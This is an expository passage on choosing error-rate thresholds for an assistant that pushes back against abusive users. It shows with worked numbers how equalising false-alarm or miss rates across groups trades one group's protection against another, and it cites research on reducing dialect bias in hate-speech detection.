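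A developer who finds a real gap between groups can make things worse by changing the threshold for the group that is worse off. Suppose an assistant pushes back against 10% of innocent users and misses 10% of violations in group A, while both error rates are 30% in group B. If the developer raises group B's threshold until only 10% of innocent users receive pushback, the assistant will miss about 59% of violations in that group, assuming its suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer instead lowers the threshold until the assistant misses only 10% of violations, about 59% of innocent users will receive pushback.

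Which error rate to equalise depends on what the pushback is for. If the violations are insults to software, missing 59% of them may be acceptable to avoid pushing back against innocent users. If they are threats against other people, those people are often also members of group B, so the change would help some of the group but leave others less protected from threats.

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose both error rates are 10% in each group and, as in the earlier invented example, 60% of those who send an insult are hostile in group A and 20% in group B. Of every 1,000 senders in group A, the assistant pushes back against 540 hostile users and 40 innocent ones, so about 7% of those it challenges are innocent. In group B, it pushes back against 180 hostile users and 80 innocent ones, so about 31% are innocent. Users who are rebuked are therefore much more likely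 not to deserve it in group B than in group A.

The only way to reduce both errors for a group is to make the assistant better at telling that group's jokes from its abuse. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed that this is at least partly possible by training a detector to find toxic language while ignoring the features that mark African American English. The detector produced substantially fewer false alarms for speakers of the dialect and was only slightly worse at detecting hate speech. Where a system can barely tell jokes from abuse, as with Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters, no threshold will treat users well. In those cases, the assistant should not push back against plain rudeness until it has learned from people who write that way.
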